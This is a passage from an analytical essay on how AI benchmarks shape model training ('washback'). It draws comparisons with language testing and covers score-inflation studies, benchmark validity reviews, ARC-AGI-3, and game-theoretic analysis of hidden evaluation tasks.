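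Kalai and colleagues trace hallucinations to pretraining, which they argue produces some even if its data contains no errors. They argue that benchmark grading helps explain why later training fails to remove them. This argument concerns incentives and is not evidence of what developers did. Users may also prefer a confident answer to an admission of ignorance, in which case developers would have had a reason to reward guessing even without benchmarks.

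### How widespread is it?

If developers raised their scores on favoured benchmarks without making their models more capable in general, the models should look more capable on those benchmarks than on others. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using a statistical model that places AI models and benchmarks on a single scale of capability and difficulty. They compared 9 benchmarks that they labelled "optimized-for" with 10 others. Models did look more capable on the first group, but only by the equivalent of two or three months of recent progress. The difference was not statistically significant, since about a fifth of random divisions of the benchmarks produced one at least as large.

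This is decent evidence against very large score inflation across the industry, but the label "optimized-for" is only a rough proxy for preparation. Ho and colleagues applied it to any benchmark on which at least one of eight developers had publicly reported a score. A developer can report a score without having prepared for the benchmark, or prepare for one and never report it, and both kinds of mislabeling would tend to hide a real difference. The benchmarks without reported scores also tended to be newer and harder. The researchers therefore left out everything from before 2024, which may not have entirely removed the problem and left few benchmarks to compare.

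The comparison also tests for score inflation rather than washback. If preparing for one coding benchmark made a model better at programming in general, its scores on unreported coding benchmarks would rise too. The comparison would then show no difference, even though the benchmark had changed the training substantially.

An average over all developers could also hide differences between them. Anthropic's Claude models did better than the statistical model predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, which tests programming, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the opposite. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that the two companies optimise for different things. Such a difference would fit Alderson and Wall's hypothesis that tests affect some teachers and learners but not others.

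However, GeoBench is one of the benchmarks on which none of the eight developers had reported a score, so Gemini's good results there more likely come from Google's general interest in images than from preparation for it. Anthropic may likewise have concentrated on code because programmers would pay for it.

### Effects on research

Benchmarks could also affect which problems researchers work on. Branford and Kraft argue that a lab with the best score wins prestige, citations, downloads and trust, so researchers design systems that can compete for the top score. As competing becomes more expensive, these rewards go increasingly to rich companies, and other lines of research may suffer. This seems plausible, but their argument is a philosophical one about injustice, and they do not measure what researchers would have studied without the benchmarks.

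The experiments behind Gemma and Llama 3 are more direct evidence, though on a smaller scale. Choosing a training mix is itself research, and benchmark scores helped these developers decide which ideas to keep.

A benchmark does not attract research just by existing. Kalai and colleagues cite the 2025 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, which reported that benchmarks for hallucination had struggled to become widely used. Teachers in Israel similarly stopped preparing for the Arabic test once they learned that little depended on it. If the comparison holds, a new benchmark for a neglected problem will do little unless customers, investors or other researchers care about the scores.

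Developers can also influence benchmarks. OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, and then used it to advertise its o3 model. According to Branford and Kraft, OpenAI and Epoch AI, the organisation that built the benchmark, kept the arrangement secret until the model's announcement. When a developer funds a benchmark in a subject it already wants to work on, we can't assume the benchmark caused the work.

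### Was the benchmark the cause?

In programming, it can be hard to tell whether benchmarks change what developers train their models to do. Developers train heavily on code, and coding benchmarks are prominent, but many customers want help with programming and would presumably want it even without the benchmarks. On Messick's definition, only training that developers would not have done without the benchmarks counts as washback.

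The most convincing evidence that benchmarks influence training would be an improvement that is useful only on a benchmark. Few customers need a model that is good at picking one of four answers, so demand does not easily explain why newer models outscored older ones on ARC and HellaSwag only when the questions were in multiple-choice form. This result is probably the best existing evidence that benchmarks changed what models learned, but it doesn't identify which benchmark was responsible, since many use multiple choice. Some of the skill could also be a side effect of adding question-and-answer data for other reasons.

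Timing could also help identify washback. In Sri Lanka, Wall and Alderson observed lessons before teachers knew what the new exam would contain. The equivalent for AI would be a developer's records of its training mix from before and after a benchmark appeared, ideally with the reasons for each change. A sudden shift towards the benchmark's kind of task would suggest washback, especially if customers' requests had stayed the same. If developers stopped training for a skill when its benchmark lost popularity, even though customers still wanted the skill, demand had probably not been sustaining the training.

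Researchers could also compare skills that are in similar demand. Suppose two languages have about the same number of users, and a popular leaderboard adds a ranking for only one of them. If models then improved faster in that language on tests unconnected with the leaderboard, the ranking would be a likely cause. But the organisers might have chosen that language because interest in it was already growing, so picking it at random would be better.

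## Can a benchmark be designed so that preparing for it improves the model?

*Evaluation for Change* (Bommasani, 2023) was an early argument in AI for judging benchmarks by their effects. Researchers usually treat evaluations as a way to study existing models. Bommasani argued that evaluations also shape future models by giving researchers a shared goal, and that an evaluation succeeds if the field changes in the way its creators wanted. This criterion resembles Morrow's washback validity. Messick's objection to Morrow applies here too, because a field can change for reasons unrelated to the evaluation.

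Bommasani argues that a benchmark gets its power from adoption, but that its creators rarely explain how they will get anyone to adopt it. Prizes can help, as the Netflix Prize did for research on recommender systems. A popular benchmark is hard to displace, even if it has known faults, because developers want to compare new models with old ones. A badly designed benchmark could therefore steer research for years.

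Bommasani also thought that money and computing power shaped language models far more than evaluation did. A survey of 32 language-model papers had found only one dataset used in more than half of them. The later experiments behind Gemma and Llama 3 suggest that benchmarks soon had more influence than this implies.

### Covering more of the construct

Messick's "validity by design" would mean removing a benchmark's faults before developers start preparing for it. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) found many such faults in *Measuring what Matters*, for which 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the benchmarks defined what they were meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, often because they concerned vague ideas such as "harmlessness". Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.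 Without these, a developer who changes the training mix and sees a slightly higher score can't tell whether the change helped.

The reviewed benchmarks show both of Messick's faults. Some reuse questions from AIME, an American mathematics exam that bans calculators. Its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score doesn't show that a model can handle larger numbers, which is difficult for language models. About a fifth of the benchmarks require answers in a particular format, which a model may struggle to follow even when it can answer the question correctly. Bean and colleagues recommend testing formatting separately and choosing tasks by random or stratified sampling from a clearly defined range. These changes should make narrow preparation less rewarding, although the review did not examine how developers respond.

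Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 of the benchmarks for their main analysis. Two benchmarks of the same ability should rank models in roughly the same order, but benchmarks of bias, or of refusing harmful requests, often did not. Benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning had the opposite problem, because a knowledge benchmark and a reasoning benchmark agreed about as well as two benchmarks of the same kind. In a smaller comparison, sharing a scoring format predicted agreement between benchmarks better than sharing a concept did.

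BBQ is often the only bias benchmark that developers report for new commercial models. One of its questions says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The correct answer is that we can't tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. A developer who trained a model for BBQ might therefore improve its reasoning without making it less biased.

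These correlations have two weaknesses as a guide to washback. As Desai and colleagues acknowledge, safety may have several parts that we shouldn't expect to correlate, so weak agreement does not prove that a benchmark is bad. Strong agreement is not entirely reassuring either, since two benchmarks may agree only because strong models are good at most things, and their scores could stop correlating once developers train for one of them.

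### A benchmark meant to direct research

ARC Prize, a non-profit foundation, builds benchmarks to guide researchers, industry and regulators towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), its report on an earlier competition, presents the next benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, as a way of "identifying what remains necessary" for AGI. The foundation offered $2 million in prizes for its 2026 competition. One of the competition's stated goals is to get more researchers to explore new ideas, and winners must make their solutions public.

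*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a set of simple games that come without instructions, so a model has to work out both the rules and the goal. Its score on each level is based on the number of actions a human needs divided by the number the model needs, squared. If a person needs 10 actions and the model needs 100, the model gets $(10/100)^2$, or 1%.

The foundation wants to influence research, but it doesn't want developers to prepare for the games themselves. It believes developers did prepare for the coloured-grid puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. A developer could have a model generate and solve millions of similar puzzles, then train on the solutions. As evidence, the foundation cites Google's Gemini 3, which used the puzzles' number-to-colour code though the prompt hadn't mentioned it. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation published only 25 games and withheld 110, which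 are harder and mostly work differently from the public ones.

An experiment at Duke University gives some idea of how well preparation transfers. Researchers built a harness, the software that manages a model's memory and tools, around three of the public games. On other public games they had not seen, the results were close to all or nothing. The harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0% on another. The foundation concludes that such engineering does not carry over to new games, though it apparently did in the first case.

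In March 2026, the best model scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on one adapted to OpenAI's models. The adapted setup preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. In November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 Astra at 100% on the adapted setup.

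Some of this rise came from how testers ran the models. OpenAI had already reported in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that retaining a model's reasoning and condensing its history made a large difference. These settings do not explain the rise on the standard setup, which is better evidence that the models themselves improved.

The rise in scores is still not evidence of good washback. Models improved at many other things in those eight months, and developers had commercial reasons to want agents that cope with unfamiliar software, so scores might have risen without anyone preparing for ARC-AGI-3. A developer could also have trained a model on thousands of imitation games, even though the real ones were withheld. To tell these possibilities apart, we would need developers' training records and scores on other tests that require exploring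 unfamiliar environments.

ARC Prize describes a "feedback loop" between its research questions and advances in AI, but does not identify an advance that ARC-AGI-3 caused. It also says that a perfect score is not proof of AGI, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals. Any influence the benchmark had on the leading developers may already be fading, because their models' scores have little room left to improve. The foundation is working on what to test next.

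### Withholding the tasks

Teachers can neglect whatever an exam leaves out if they know what that is. Private benchmarks take away some of this knowledge. Truong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Evaluation*, analyse the effect as a game between an evaluator and a developer, each of whom may know about only some of the tasks that matter to society. The evaluator announces how it will choose and score tasks. The developer then chooses a model, and finally the evaluator draws the tasks and publishes the score. The developer wants the highest score, while the evaluator wants the model with the highest value of

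$$u(\theta) = \sum_{f \in F} \mu(f)\, f(\theta)$$

where $F$ is the set of all tasks that matter, $f(\theta)$ is how well model $\theta$ does on task $f$, and $\mu(f)$ is that task's share of the total importance.

Truong and colleagues prove that, for any fixed list of tasks that an evaluator publishes and that leaves something out, there are circumstances in which the developer's best choice is not the best model for society. For example, a very important task might be missing from the list and need a different model from the one that scores highest, but the developer would gain nothing by choosing that model. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't mean that every published benchmark fails. Publishing the list would do no harm if the training that raised scores on it also helped with everything missing from it.

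Now suppose the evaluator draws one task at random from a hidden collection. The developer does best by choosing the model with the highest expected score, based on its beliefs about what the collection might contain. Truong and colleagues prove that society then loses at most $4B$ times the total variation distance between the developer's beliefs and the tasks' true importance. $B$ is the most that the choice of model can change performance on any one task, and the distance runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. If the developer expects tasks in proportion to their importance, the distance is 0 and the developer chooses the best model for society.

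Hiding a benchmark's tasks can give a developer a reason to improve its model even on tasks that the evaluator has never thought of. If a developer knows of an obscure safety problem and suspects that the evaluator might test for it, the developer has a reason to fix it. But this only works if the developer overestimates the range of what the evaluator tests. If it correctly guesses that the hidden tasks are all about programming in English, hiding them gives it no reason to train for anything else.

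A score based on one task is also very noisy, so a practical leaderboard needs more tasks, and developers learn something from each one they see. If the evaluator reveals tasks in repeated rounds and never changes the mix it draws from, the limit becomes

$$\text{loss} \le \frac{4Bm}{m+|F|}$$

where $m$ is the number of tasks revealed so far and $|F|$ is the number of all tasks that matter. Suppose there are 100 such tasks and the evaluator reveals five per round. The limit is $0.19B$ after one round and $0.67B$ after four. After seven rounds it is $1.04B$, which tells us nothing, because the loss can never be more than $B$ anyway. The true loss could be far below the limit at every stage. On the other hand, the formula assumes that the developer knows about every task and starts with accurate beliefs about their importance, which is generous.

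Truong and colleagues propose that the evaluator keep looking for gaps in the benchmark's coverage, for instance by following up users' complaints, and add tasks that fill them. Replacing old questions with new ones of the same kind would not be enough, since developers would still learn which kinds to expect.

They tested this in a simulation based on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They estimated eight underlying skills from 48 models' answers and gave the simulated evaluator tasks that covered only four. When the evaluator published its tasks, the developer neglected the other four skills, however many tasks there were. When the evaluator hid its tasks, a developer who knew about all eight skills and had enough tasks of its own came close to the best model for society. Over 200 rounds, the loss kept growing if the evaluator never corrected its gaps, but rose and then fell if it did.

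The simulation did not involve training any real models. The developer had a fixed budget to divide among the skills, so improving one always left less for the others. In real training, practice at one skill often helps with another, and a published benchmark would then do less damage than it did in the simulation.

### Openness and good preparation

Frederiksen and Collins recommended that a test's users learn how it works, which is almost the opposite of secrecy. The Sri Lankan exam supports this to some extent, because many teachers did not know what it was testing and so could hardly prepare pupils well. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes in a benchmark, or to notice if its owner favours a paying client.

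In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues suggest hiding a benchmark's questions while publishing its design, as the College Board does with the SAT, an American university admissions test. The College Board keeps current questions confidential but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. The researchers point out that keeping questions secret is harder in AI. To test a commercial model, the evaluator usually has to send each question to the developer's servers, where the developer could store it and later train on it.

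Publishing a benchmark's design while hiding its tasks is a reasonable compromise, but it conflicts with part of the argument for hidden tasks. Hiding tasks broadens preparation only while developers are unsure what the benchmark covers, and a detailed public design would remove much of that uncertainty. If the design lists only reading and writing, a developer can safely ignore speaking. Publishing the design is therefore safest when it covers most of the abilities that matter.

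### Predicting washback

Some language testers now investigate washback before a test is final. In *Investigating the washback potential of the BCT-S*, a British Council study, Allen (2025) showed an English speaking test to nine Japanese senior high school teachers and asked them to imagine that it had become a nationwide requirement for university admission. Their answers suggested that lessons might include more speaking and a wider range of speaking tasks, but that the effect would depend on factors such as the school's goals, how far the test overlapped with existing teaching, and whether students were willing to speak.

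Such interviews are cheap and can reveal obstacles that a test's designers have missed. They are less reliable as forecasts because teachers can misjudge how they will teach, as those in Hong Kong did.

In *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, the blogger shash42 suggests imagining a model trained on enough tasks like an AI benchmark's to score 90%, then asking what it would have learned and what it would still be unable to do. PostTrainBench, for example, gives AI agents ten hours and one processor to improve small language models, and is supposed to measure progress towards AI that improves itself. The most promising strategy is to find a stronger model's written reasoning online and train the small model to imitate it. A developer whose model is already the strongest has no stronger model to copy, so getting better at PostTrainBench may be little evidence of progress towards self-improvement.

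shash42 also criticises designers who try to make scores at launch as low as possible. Suppose a model solves 70% of the candidate tasks, and the designer keeps only the 30% it failed. The model's score on the finished benchmark is 0%. If its failures were purely a matter of chance, another model of the same ability would score 70%, and people would see enormous progress where there was none. Real failures are not purely chance, but even a partial effect would exaggerate progress.

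AI researchers also have an advantage over educators because they could go beyond a thought experiment. Before releasing a benchmark, they could train one copy of a model on tasks that imitate it and another on the same amount of ordinary data. They could then compare the copies on other tests of the same ability and on abilities the benchmark leaves out. shash42 already recommends training small models to expose shortcuts. Such a trial wouldn't show what a large developer would do with far more resources, or whether developers would care about the benchmark.

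### The missing exam board

Someone also has to keep a benchmark up to date after its release. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five people who had developed AI safety benchmarks. Only one regularly updated his, and he gave each dataset an estimated expiry date because he assumed developers would soon train on it. The others had not updated theirs and had no plans to. One of them had meant to, but lost the incentive because nobody could tell him or his colleagues whether anyone was using the benchmark.

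The interviewees in industry said that their safety evaluations relied on user feedback, usage logs and attempts to make models misbehave, rather than on published benchmarks. One participant saw no clear consequences for a good or bad score, except that a good one let a company say its product was fine. Five people, recruited mostly through the researchers' contacts and social media, can't represent the whole field. But if their experience is common, many safety benchmarks have stakes as low as the Israeli Arabic test's, and better questions alone would not give them much washback.

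An exam board is better placed than a benchmark's creator to make preparation useful. It can write new questions every year, and it usually works with a ministry that sets the syllabus and universities that act on the results. In Japan, for instance, informatics was already a compulsory school subject when it was added to the Common Test. In AI, anyone can publish a benchmark, but model developers decide what to train on and which scores to advertise. Li and colleagues found no established norms even for when to retire a benchmark.

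Face recognition has something closer to an exam board. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tests vendors' systems on the same hidden images, which gives vendors little chance to practise on them, and publishes the results. Government bodies and the biometrics industry use the test widely, so vendors have a reason to care about their scores. However, the agency does not control how vendors train their systems, and recognising a face is much easier to define than reasoning or safety.
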